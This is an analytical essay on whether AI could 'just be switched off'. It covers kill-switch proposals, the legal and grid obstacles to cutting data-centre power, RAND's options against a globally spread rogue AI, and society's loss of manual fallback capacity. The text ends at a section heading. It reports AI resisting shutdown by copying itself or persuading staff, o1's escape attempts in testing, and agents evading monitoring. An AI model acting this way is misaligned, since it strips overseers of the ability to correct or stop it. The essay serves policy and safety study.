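# The assumption that AI could just be switched off, and its reliance on working manual operation

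## What does "we could just switch it off" claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

People who doubt that artificial intelligence poses a serious danger often answer that humans could turn it off. They reason that an AI system is a machine like any other, running on computers whose electricity supply people control. In debates about AI risk, people mostly use this argument to answer worries about loss of control, where human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. They argue that if somebody can always stop the system, a flaw in it need never grow into a disaster.

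A switch-off means deliberately stopping an AI system, or ending its use in a function, whether for one model or for many. (A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once.) The claim that "we could just switch it off" assumes that the off switch works. It also assumes, though people seldom say so, that whatever the AI was doing can either wait or carry on without it. This second assumption needs no argument where the AI drafts emails, but where it balances a power grid or schedules operating theatres, it depends on the fallback, meaning whatever keeps a function going after its normal automated system has stopped. The oldest fallback is manual operation, in which people run the function with their own judgement and hands, using paper or simple controls in place of the automated system.

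### Who makes the claim

Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, calls "Can't we just switch it off?" a common rebuke to fears about AI. A year earlier, the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* summed up the attitude of several well-known doubters as "Just turn the computer off, bro", citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics blogger Noah Smith. That summary is a caricature, and one reader objected in the comments that Aaronson had asked only for a specific account of how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, then OpenAI's expected next models, would kill everyone. The essay is fairer when it traces the underlying intuition to everyday experience, in which computers are not dangerous and have no arms or legs.

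In 2023, staff at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked in earnest whether people could simply unplug AI if it became too dangerous. They put the question to an AI researcher they had invited.

President Donald Trump has expressed confidence in less specific terms. On 10 September he told reporters that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Three days later he said that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that" (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), and the day after that he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). He also wrote in a post that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Scribner, *Trump says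 a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). In the spring he had sounded less sure that the means were in place. When Fox Business asked whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he answered "there should be" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). That answer meant that he wanted a switch, and the government's power over companies is a power to give them orders. In neither remark did he say what would do the AI's work once an order had been given.

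People who are frightened of AI also rely on the assumption that it can be switched off, but as a safeguard of last resort rather than a reason not to worry. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who warned in December 2024 that systems might soon be dangerous enough for people to think seriously about unplugging them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, responded to Trump's April remark by calling for a "robust off-switch" built into the chips. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push in Congress for a kill-switch law in September 2026.

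Axios also observes that most people find AI "only modestly useful, a more clever Google search", while those who build it see something far more powerful. This may help explain why the claim feels so obvious. Somebody who uses a chatbot to polish presentations can easily picture life without it, because losing it would mean only some irritation and a slower afternoon. That picture is accurate for their own use, but it is a poor guide to a control room or a pharmacy warehouse, where the person who depends on an automated system may never have seen it.

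### Three versions of the claim

"It" in "switch it off" can refer to at least three things, and they differ a good deal in what they demand.

The mildest version is to stop one model. A company discovers that its latest release behaves badly and cuts the servers' power or network connection. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks a local cut-off of this sort is probably trivial. "You literally unplug a cable," he told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Customers then switch to another AI system, either an older version or a competitor's product, so hardly anyone has to do the work by hand.

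Stopping every running copy of many models is a much larger undertaking. People might want this if they could not tell which models were affected, or if they suspected that a fault in one was present in the rest. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines a case in which an AI adviser inside one company secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems, while everyone outside still believes the systems are distinct. Switching suppliers would then achieve nothing. Vermeer thinks a global stop would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but that difficulty concerns whether the AI itself can be stopped. If the stop succeeded, every organisation that had planned to fall back on a different model would lose that model too. To users, this would look much like a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail or defect at about the same time, except that humans would have chosen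 the moment.

Switching AI off can also mean ending its use in a function, such as electricity dispatch, which involves continually deciding which power stations run, and at what output, so that supply matches demand. A grid operator that no longer trusted its AI dispatcher could stop acting on the system's instructions without shutting down any model. It would not need a kill switch or the AI company's cooperation, but it would immediately need another way to dispatch power.

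One critic of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* defended this last version, arguing that the essay's story requires the AI to control "end-effectors", the physical means by which software acts on the world, such as robot factories, armed drones and laboratories that can make viruses. If humans stay in charge of those, the critic wrote, the catastrophe never arrives, however clever the program is. This is a good argument about weapons, but it is harder to apply where the dangerous equipment is also useful. Much of that equipment is controlled by operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical things such as pumps, breakers and furnaces. After taking AI out, people can do without a drone, but they still have to run a waterworks.

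People who argue that AI could just be switched off tend to move from one version of the claim to another. A company that withdraws a chatbot in an afternoon shows that it can stop one model whose users have alternatives. That tells us very little about whether a power grid could run without AI, and almost nothing about what would happen in a week when no AI supplier was available to anyone.

### What would count as success

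Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall the switch that most people have in mind: "In a factory, it's one big switch, and it shuts off all the machines". He added that for AI such a switch is more an aspiration than a reality. A factory also makes nothing after an emergency stop. Managers accept this because customers can usually wait for the goods, and because the same staff can restart the same machines once they have cleared the fault. If an AI system keeps a city's water flowing and the fault lies in its own judgement, residents may not be able to wait, and staff may not be able to clear the fault and restart the system.

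A reasonable test of success is therefore that the AI stops and essential services continue or return in time. Essential services are those whose loss would soon seriously harm people, such as water, power, food distribution, emergency care, and the communications and payments they depend on. "In time" means while stocks and manual operation can still cover what people need. Services don't have to run at full normal output, so a hospital that postpones routine surgery for a month but keeps its emergency department open passes the test.

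Defenders of the switch can fairly object that this standard is too strict. If the alternative is extinction, a switch-off that causes a terrible winter is still the right choice, and it would be perverse to call it a failure. Arithmetically, they are correct. Let L be the harm if a dangerous AI keeps running, C the harm that the switch-off does, and p the probability that the AI is dangerous. If stopping the AI reliably averts the danger, stopping it is worthwhile whenever p is greater than C/L. If C is one hundredth of L, any probability above 1 per cent justifies the switch-off.

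The same arithmetic is a problem for the claim as people normally use it. By "we could just switch it off", they mean that switching it off would do little harm. But C could rise as people come to rely on AI. If it reached a fifth of L, again purely as an illustration, decision-makers would have to be more than 20 per cent sure of the danger before acting, when the evidence would probably be partial and disputed. They might leave a working switch unused because using it would do too much harm.

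### Resistance and dependence

Most writing on the subject concerns a different obstacle, that a capable AI might resist being switched off. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that a system can seldom reach a goal after being shut down, so one that pursues goals over many steps has a reason to stay on, whatever its goal. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to adopt the same few intermediate aims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot that is told to fetch coffee and disables its own off switch, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI would not need to be conscious or fear death to resist. It could do so by technical means, such as copying itself to another server, or by social ones, such as talking the staff out of shutting it down.

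Early signs of this appeared in late 2024, when the testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to escape when given indications that it would soon be shut down. It did so in a small percentage of runs, under strongly worded prompts to achieve its goal at all costs, and Apollo did not take the attempts as evidence that o1 could have succeeded.

Unlike the objection from resistance, the objection from dependence applies even if the system shuts down as soon as it is told to. Somebody would still have to route the ambulances, for example. A reader living in China, commenting on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, described a place where almost everything needs an internet connection and where losing it for a few weeks would do significant harm. That harm would occur without any machine resisting shutdown.

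Resistance to shutdown and dependence on the system can occur separately. A chatbot that copied itself to hidden servers would resist shutdown even if nobody depended on it, and a dispatch system that never resisted shutdown might still be one that a country could not do without for an hour. Research into corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown, can help only with the first problem, and training control-room staff can help only with the second.

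They overlap on persuasion. Hastings-Woodhouse lists it among the ways an AI might avoid shutdown, and mentions Sam Altman's speculation that AI systems may one day be capable of superhuman persuasion. But where people depend heavily on a system, ordinary persuasion would be enough. If the system argued that patients would die if it were shut down, it could be telling the truth, and the people deciding would know that.

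### The premises

Spelled out in full, the claim needs six things to be true.

1. **Someone notices and decides.** People have to see that something is wrong, and a person with authority has to act on it. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, fed the technicians false readings while it did so, and the essay that borrows its name supposes that a hostile AI would do the same to human experts' screens. Deciding is hard as well. "The problem is, there are people involved," Nitzberg told Hall, and those people may have to choose before they have all the information. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even where building one was easy, because shutting down carries competitive and operational costs.

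2. **The order reaches the system.** Whoever gives the order needs to know where the AI is running and needs a means of stopping it there. For one company's own servers this may be simple. For copies in many countries, under many owners, it is not.

3. **People can do the work by hand.** What matters is manual capacity: the share of normal output that manual operation can deliver with the people, skills and equipment at hand. The enemy of manual capacity is deskilling, the loss of an ability by people who have left the task to a machine, or who never learned it. The second half of that definition matters over longer periods. A veteran may be rusty; a recruit who arrived after the automation has nothing to go rusty.

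4. **Usable hardware exists.** Restoring a service usually means running some replacement system on some computer, connected to working sensors and controllers. If the AI, or an attacker, has damaged or infected the existing machines, then people need clean ones, in sufficient numbers, in the right places.

5. **The recovery software deserves trust.** Trusted software is software that the people restoring a system have good reason to believe contains no hidden or hostile behaviour. A backup copy meets that standard only if somebody can say where it came from and what has happened to it since. If the AI under suspicion wrote or maintained the software, that becomes a difficult thing to say.

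6. **All of this happens in time.** Every other premise could hold and the switch-off could still fail, because the replacement came into service a fortnight after the stocks ran out.

Public discussion concentrates on the top of the list. In Hall's survey of expert opinion, the remark closest to the lower half comes from Eran Kahana, a fellow at Stanford Law School, who thinks of a kill switch as a collection of measures that can stop, isolate and "safely degrade" an AI system. A fallback provides safe degradation. Kahana emphasizes that companies should have policies ready before anything goes wrong. This is sensible, but a policy that tells staff to revert to manual operation works only if they are able to do so.

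Some switch-offs need only some of the conditions on the list. If people can meet essential needs by hand indefinitely, spare hardware and trusted software are convenient but not essential, and rebuilding can take a year. If stocks will last until rebuilding is finished, nobody needs to produce anything by hand in the meantime, although skilled people still have to do the rebuilding. Manual capacity, stocks and fast recovery can partly substitute for one another, but nothing on the list can replace noticing the problem or getting the switch-off order through.

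When a switch-off does need all six premises to hold, moderate doubts about each add up. If, for illustration, each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding and the chances are independent, the probability that all six hold is about 53 per cent (0.9⁶). The chances are probably not independent, so the joint probability could be as low as 40 per cent, if no two premises ever failed together, or as high as 90 per cent, if they always did.

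Backups provide less protection when they share a weakness. Suppose a hospital has two fallbacks for its prescribing system, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the hospital loses both one time in a hundred. If the same fault always disables both, perhaps because they run on the same cloud provider, it loses both one time in ten, and the second fallback adds no protection. Engineers call this common-cause failure, meaning that several supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason. The number of backups is therefore an unreliable measure of safety, because it doesn't show whether they share a weakness.

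### How long is "in time"?

Whether the last premise holds depends on two durations. Survival time is how long stocks and manual operation can meet essential needs after a switch-off. Recovery time is how long it takes to bring a trusted replacement system into service, and it depends heavily on machines and spare parts. The switch-off succeeds if recovery time is shorter than survival time.

Survival time has a simple formula for a single service whose product people can store. Let e be the essential share of normal output, m the manual capacity and S the stock, which one counts in days of normal output. After the switch-off, people use up e each day and manual operation supplies m. When m is below e, the difference has to come out of the stock, which shrinks by e − m every day and therefore lasts for

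survival time = S / (e − m) days.

Suppose people need 60 per cent of normal output (e = 0.6), the stock equals ten days of normal output (S = 10), and recovery takes 30 days. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Manual capacity (m) | Daily draw on the stock (e − m) | Survival time | Does a 30-day recovery arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | none | no limit | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 50 days | yes, with 20 days to spare |
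| 0.2 | 0.4 | 25 days | no, five days late |
| 0 | 0.6 | about 17 days | no, about 13 days late |

An operator with a manual capacity of 0.2 could close the gap by raising its stock from ten days to just over twelve, because 30 days at a draw of 0.4 uses up twelve. It could also train enough people to lift manual capacity above about 0.27, or shorten the recovery to less than 25 days. The cheapest option will vary, since a fuel depot can build another tank but a blood bank cannot keep its stock for long.

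As manual capacity declines, survival time falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With the same e and S, a drop in capacity from 0.55 to 0.50 cuts survival time from 200 days to 100, while a drop from 0.25 to 0.20 shortens it by less than four days. An organisation that starts well prepared therefore loses most of its margin early in the decline, while its manual capacity still looks adequate and 100 days still seems long enough.

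The formula optimistically assumes that manual operation begins at full strength on the first day. In practice, somebody first has to find the paper forms and call in the retired dispatcher. If manual operation takes d days to start, and the stock lasts that long, survival time shrinks by d × m / (e − m). A five-day delay reduces the 50-day case to 40 days and the 25-day case to 22.5. Even an operator with ample manual capacity needs enough stock to cover the delay, which for five days at e = 0.6 is three days' worth. "No limit" is also slightly optimistic, since it assumes that people can keep up the pace and that the simple controls do not wear out.

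Some services have almost no stock. An ambulance service cannot store answered calls, and a grid holds little electricity in reserve compared with what its customers use in a day. If S is zero, survival time is also zero for any m below e. For these services, manual capacity has to cover the essential share from the moment the AI stops, because even a quick recovery cannot make up for the interval. Other services can run for a while on stock from a warehouse, but that stock is useful only while the trucks have fuel and the pharmacy has power. A service with a long survival time of its own may therefore fail early because it depends on one that has none.

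All of this assumes that somebody knows m. Everyday records show output and stock but not manual capacity, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. An operator who believed m was 0.4 when it was really 0.2 would plan a 30-day recovery and expect to have 20 days to spare. The operator would discover the error only after switching the AI off, when the stock fell at twice the expected rate over the first few days.

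## Can the AI itself be stopped, and what else would stop with it?

How hard it is to stop an AI depends mostly on where it is running and who controls the hardware. Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial and a global one almost impossible, but also thinks local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. Several other measures lie between those extremes. The wider ones reach more copies of the AI, but they also take away more of the power, communications and computers that people would need to keep services going.

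### From monitoring to the power supply

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out six levels of response that American authorities could use against a system that had escaped the control of its deployer, the organisation running it. Responders would move to the next level only when the earlier measures had failed.

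| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its access rights | Developer or cloud provider | The system has access that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
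| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, exchange points, owners of shared data centres | Officials must reach many private firms, using powers that are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Cut grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

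Cutting grid power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise measure. A data centre may house many companies' machines, and a power cut affects all of them.

The early rungs already show some weakness. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may be able to get round monitoring. Agents have also obtained and used accounts unknown to their operators. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Companies are therefore experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agent and shut down the resources it needs.

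The later rungs matter if the developer refuses to act, if it cannot act, if the system has turned the developer's own controls against it, or if people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable hostile system would try to bring about all four conditions together. If it succeeded, they would be a common-cause failure rather than independent events.

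Nitzberg suggested to Hall a design that would avoid some of these problems. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if the message did not arrive. Officials could then stop a runaway system without finding it, simply by no longer sending the message. But a fault at the sending end would also stop every chip that relied on the message, including those serving hospitals and utilities. The more reliable shutdown would be worth the added risk of an accidental one only if those hospitals and utilities had a fallback.

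### Why American officials could not cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware rather than a threat to civilisation, since officials facing such a threat might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the system gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments from them. The original developer has no operational control over this copy or its hardware, so it cannot simply switch the system off.

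Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) finds that in such a case neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the electricity quickly. American grid law makes no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in an emergency of this kind, or a computing facility whose activity harms people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. They might eventually get an order, but by then the system could be running somewhere else.

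Officials would also have to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a dangerous copy are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. Even a perfect emergency law would not solve this problem. Colgan and colleagues also accept that some agents may be able to re-establish themselves elsewhere faster than officials can detect them and issue an order, which would make disconnection unlikely to work.

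Vermeer's remark about unplugging a cable is consistent with this. He was describing what is technically possible for somebody who knows where the system is and controls the equipment. The Brown paper describes a government that lacks that control and has to obtain it from a reluctant or compromised firm. The law on disconnection hardly matters when the operator cooperates.

### Backup power

Even if the order goes through and the utility opens the breaker, the data centre will probably keep working, because its owners designed it to survive a power failure. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running without the grid. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, lists three sudden transfers to backup power in the area served by the Virginia utility Dominion: about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024, a similar amount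 in February 2025, and about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026.

NERC sets North American grid standards, and its *Incident Review* of the July 2024 event describes how data centres switch to backup power. When the grid voltage dips, batteries take over at once. They can carry the load only briefly, but long enough to start a backup generator if the grid stays down. Instead of batteries, some facilities use a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Many data centres also have controls that count disturbances and typically move the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it to the grid by hand.

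In 2024 a failed component on a transmission line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Around 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid on the third dip and did not return for hours. In July 2026 a fault on one line again caused load to leave the grid, and data-centre operators moved it back within 30 minutes, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). An engineer who designs these power systems wrote in Power Magazine that when load transfers off the grid in this way, the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

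The federal government also relies on data centres' ability to run without grid power. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, during a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to keep running on their backup generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning.

These events are good evidence about the first few hours but little evidence about the first few weeks, because nobody was trying to stop the computers or block deliveries of diesel. Officials with access to the building could also have the generators shut off, but that would be rung 4, the shutdown of a facility, and would require authority over the site itself.

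The Virginia events also show that disconnecting data centres affects everyone else on the grid. When demand suddenly disappears, power stations briefly produce too much, and frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026 the first wave of transfers, 2,970 megawatts, raised the voltage enough to set off a second wave of 1,099 megawatts. PJM's operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, without significant harm to reliability. NERC notes that planners have historically prepared for losing large power stations, not this much demand at once, and that a badly controlled reconnection could also cause problems. A government cutting off many sites would want to do it gradually, with the grid operator's help, but this would leave the AI running for longer.

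### RAND's options for stopping AI everywhere

If the AI has spread across the world, closing individual buildings will not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic danger, so decision-makers would accept damage they would never otherwise consider.

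The most violent option is for the United States to detonate nuclear warheads in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse induces high voltages in conductors on the ground and could destroy the electronics that run the AI. At the benchmark peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which can ruin small components. But one explosion produces a field near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

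Vermeer thinks the effect on real equipment may be impossible to know without setting off a pulse. Buildings weaken the pulse, with a windowless metal-clad one reducing the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable, and a power grid is largely made of them. The pulse might therefore spare much of the AI's hardware while destroying the electricity supply to homes and waterworks. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. He considers the option unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances, and even then people would have to be confident they were hurting the AI more than themselves.

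The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic between networks, disabling the central servers behind the internet's address book, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. Interfering with traffic would require near-simultaneous control of most of the world's largest network providers, many of them outside the United States. Disabling the address servers looks more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the addresses would keep most lookups working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would depend on this system as people do.

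Physical disconnection would be more reliable but take far more work. By one count, more than 1,500 internet exchange points are active, and companies operate or plan more than 600 submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Some traffic would still get through by satellite and private links, so the AI might be slowed rather than isolated. Any of these shutdowns would also interrupt industrial control, finance, public safety and traffic management. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

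Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with narrower AI. Programs he calls digital vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" program would look for the rogue system and delete it. In principle, this is more precise than setting off a nuclear explosion or shutting down the internet, but the tools are speculative, and nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated AI. They could also escape control. Even if they worked as intended, the vermin would occupy computers that a hospital or grid operator might need.

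Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a globally distributed AI reliably, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning before a crisis. His study is a preliminary assessment by one researcher, and it deliberately leaves out local measures and international cooperation, either of which might work better. It is still strong evidence against the confident claim that AI could just be switched off, because it covers the options people would probably mean by switching AI off everywhere.

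Participants in a RAND exercise were similarly pessimistic. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. The players acted as the committee of senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. They also struggled to identify the attacker, and favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Their three priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan drawn up beforehand. An exercise cannot show how a real attack would go, but it is notable that players who had tried to stop the AI wanted infrastructure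 that could withstand the attempt.

### What recovery would have to do without

When a company stops one model, the people affected still have telephones, electricity, suppliers and other software. Shutting down a facility also stops the other services in that building, which may include someone's backup. An internet shutdown leaves the backup intact, but people may be unable to reach it or the engineers who know how to install it. After an electromagnetic pulse, the only copy of the backup may be on a computer that no longer works, and the town may have no power.

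Wider measures therefore both shorten survival time and lengthen recovery time. If losing the internet cut the earlier hypothetical service's manual capacity from 0.4 to 0.2, because staff could no longer order supplies or call in help, recovery would come five days too late instead of with 20 days to spare. This assumes that the shutdown would not delay recovery, but it probably would, since engineers would have to obtain parts and software without their usual means of requesting them.

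Cutting power to data centres in one place can affect people far away. Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a cluster of data centres would be preferable to an electromagnetic pulse, which is surely right. But he also cites an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia. A power cut that actually took that cluster offline would come close to a partial internet shutdown.

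Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe how AI and infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and it is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. If AI helps to balance the grid, cutting the AI's power would leave the grid operator to absorb a sudden loss of demand, like the one in Virginia, without one of the tools it uses to keep the power on.

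All this favours acting early, while a narrow measure is still enough. But early action relies on weaker evidence, and people who wait until they are sure may find that only the damaging options are left. Preparing in advance can ease this trade-off by making a wide shutdown less harmful. Vermeer's warning of massive harm is about an internet shutdown without earlier efforts to build resilience. A utility with its own radio network and locally stored software would lose much less in such a shutdown than one that kept everything in the cloud.

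### What the kill-switch proposals would require

By the autumn of 2026, politicians were considering a kill switch for AI. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objected that it remained unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The most detailed answer is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Lieu, a Democrat, introduced in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Hall reported in mid-September that it was still in committee.

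The bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Such incidents include loss of control, an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but its request would not suspend the order, and defying the order could cost it $20 million a day.

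This would strengthen rung 3, the shutdown of a model by its developer, and officials would check afterwards that the company had obeyed. The bill would do less about the scenario in the Brown white paper, because the developer does not control the mid-sized firm's copy. The firm itself would probably fall below the revenue threshold, unless the Secretary used the power to redefine which companies the law covers. The bill also gives no one a new power to disconnect electricity. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

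When writing the rules, the Secretary would only have to consider the bill's provisions on fallback. These include the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated set of responses, one of which is to move an operation that depends on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version". This is a weak duty, because the Secretary could consider backups without requiring any. Even a strong rule would bind the AI company, which has no authority over staffing at a waterworks and may not know that the waterworks relies on its model. An earlier version of the model might also have the fault that prompted the shutdown.

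Some other provisions would help indirectly. The graduated responses include slowing a model down, which might give a control room time to switch to manual operation. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model so that it could be restored if the alarm proved false. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, but a warning that arrives with the shutdown is too late for an operator without trained staff.

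Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems in September, shortly after his company's chief executive called for slower AI progress. According to Hall, Clark's suggestion did not include a requirement that users be able to manage without the AI.

The UK government, by contrast, has rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection in the headline is that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. That is a reasonable point about the reach of a British switch, which could not stop an American company's model from running in America, but Britain would still need a fallback. If the American bill became law, an order from Washington could stop a model that a British hospital was using, and the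 hospital would have to carry on without it whether or not Britain had its own switch.

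## Why do critics expect the fallback to disappear before anyone needs it?

A hospital can carry on without its AI only if enough staff can still prescribe and schedule by hand. Some critics of the switch-off argument expect hospitals, utilities and many other organisations to lose the ability to work manually before they need it, without anyone deciding to give it up. Writers made similar predictions long before AI existed, though their reasons differed.

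### From Butler to Kaczynski

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines, and quotes at length from the treatise that persuaded them. The treatise predicts that if every machine vanished at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few miserable survivors. But in this scenario people also lose their clothes, their knives, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanical laws, so they cannot build anything again. Switching off an AI system would not take all of this away, so the six-week prediction is almost no guide to what would follow. The loss of knowledge is more relevant, because a society that lost only its machines could begin to rebuild them, whereas deskilling slowly removes the knowledge as well.

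Butler's author admits that rebelling against the machines while they are still weak would cause "infinite suffering", but recommends it anyway because a later rebellion would be worse. In effect, he is claiming that C in the earlier arithmetic, the harm from switching the machines off, grows with every year of delay.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took Butler's warning seriously in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that a machine's operation is "at any time open to human interference", but his reasons were speed and missing information. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand, because the muscles send back no sense of the body's position. Similarly, people with a working off switch may not know "until too late"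 that they should use it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The owner in that example could have stopped the factory on any day without anyone suffering for lack of bottles. Wiener's argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that people will notice a problem in time, not that they could manage without the machine. He adds that automation deprives designers and operators of an "effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions. Operators who cannot follow a machine's reasoning will probably struggle to take over its work.

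In a 1976 passage that Nicholas Carr quotes at Edge, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum describes computers so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can remove them "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He rightly called this "virtually a tautology", since it defines an indispensable computer without explaining which computers are indispensable or how they become so.

Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematics teacher turned domestic terrorist, gave a fuller account of how this could happen in his manifesto. His bombs killed three people and injured nearly two dozen over 17 years, according to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013). The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published the manifesto in September 1995 on the understanding that the attacks would stop, according to ABA Journal's *April 3, 1996*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted a passage from it in a book about intelligent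 machines, and Bill Joy (2000) brought the passage to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. He still quoted the passage because he saw some merit in its reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. He argues that people would then let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions brought better results. He does not think people would hand over power voluntarily or that the machines would seize it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for humans to make intelligently. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

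Kaczynski's argument relies only on dependence, and it does not need Butler's scenario in which all tools and knowledge are destroyed. Its weak point is the step from "machines do it better" to "people can no longer do it". After a switch-off, people would need only the essential share of normal output, which a clumsy manual method might provide. Kaczynski does not explain why people would have let that method lapse.

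Joy also recounts discussing Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy thought Hillis was at peace with the prospect, but the drift Kaczynski described also happens through gradual changes that people get used to.

### Christiano's point of no return

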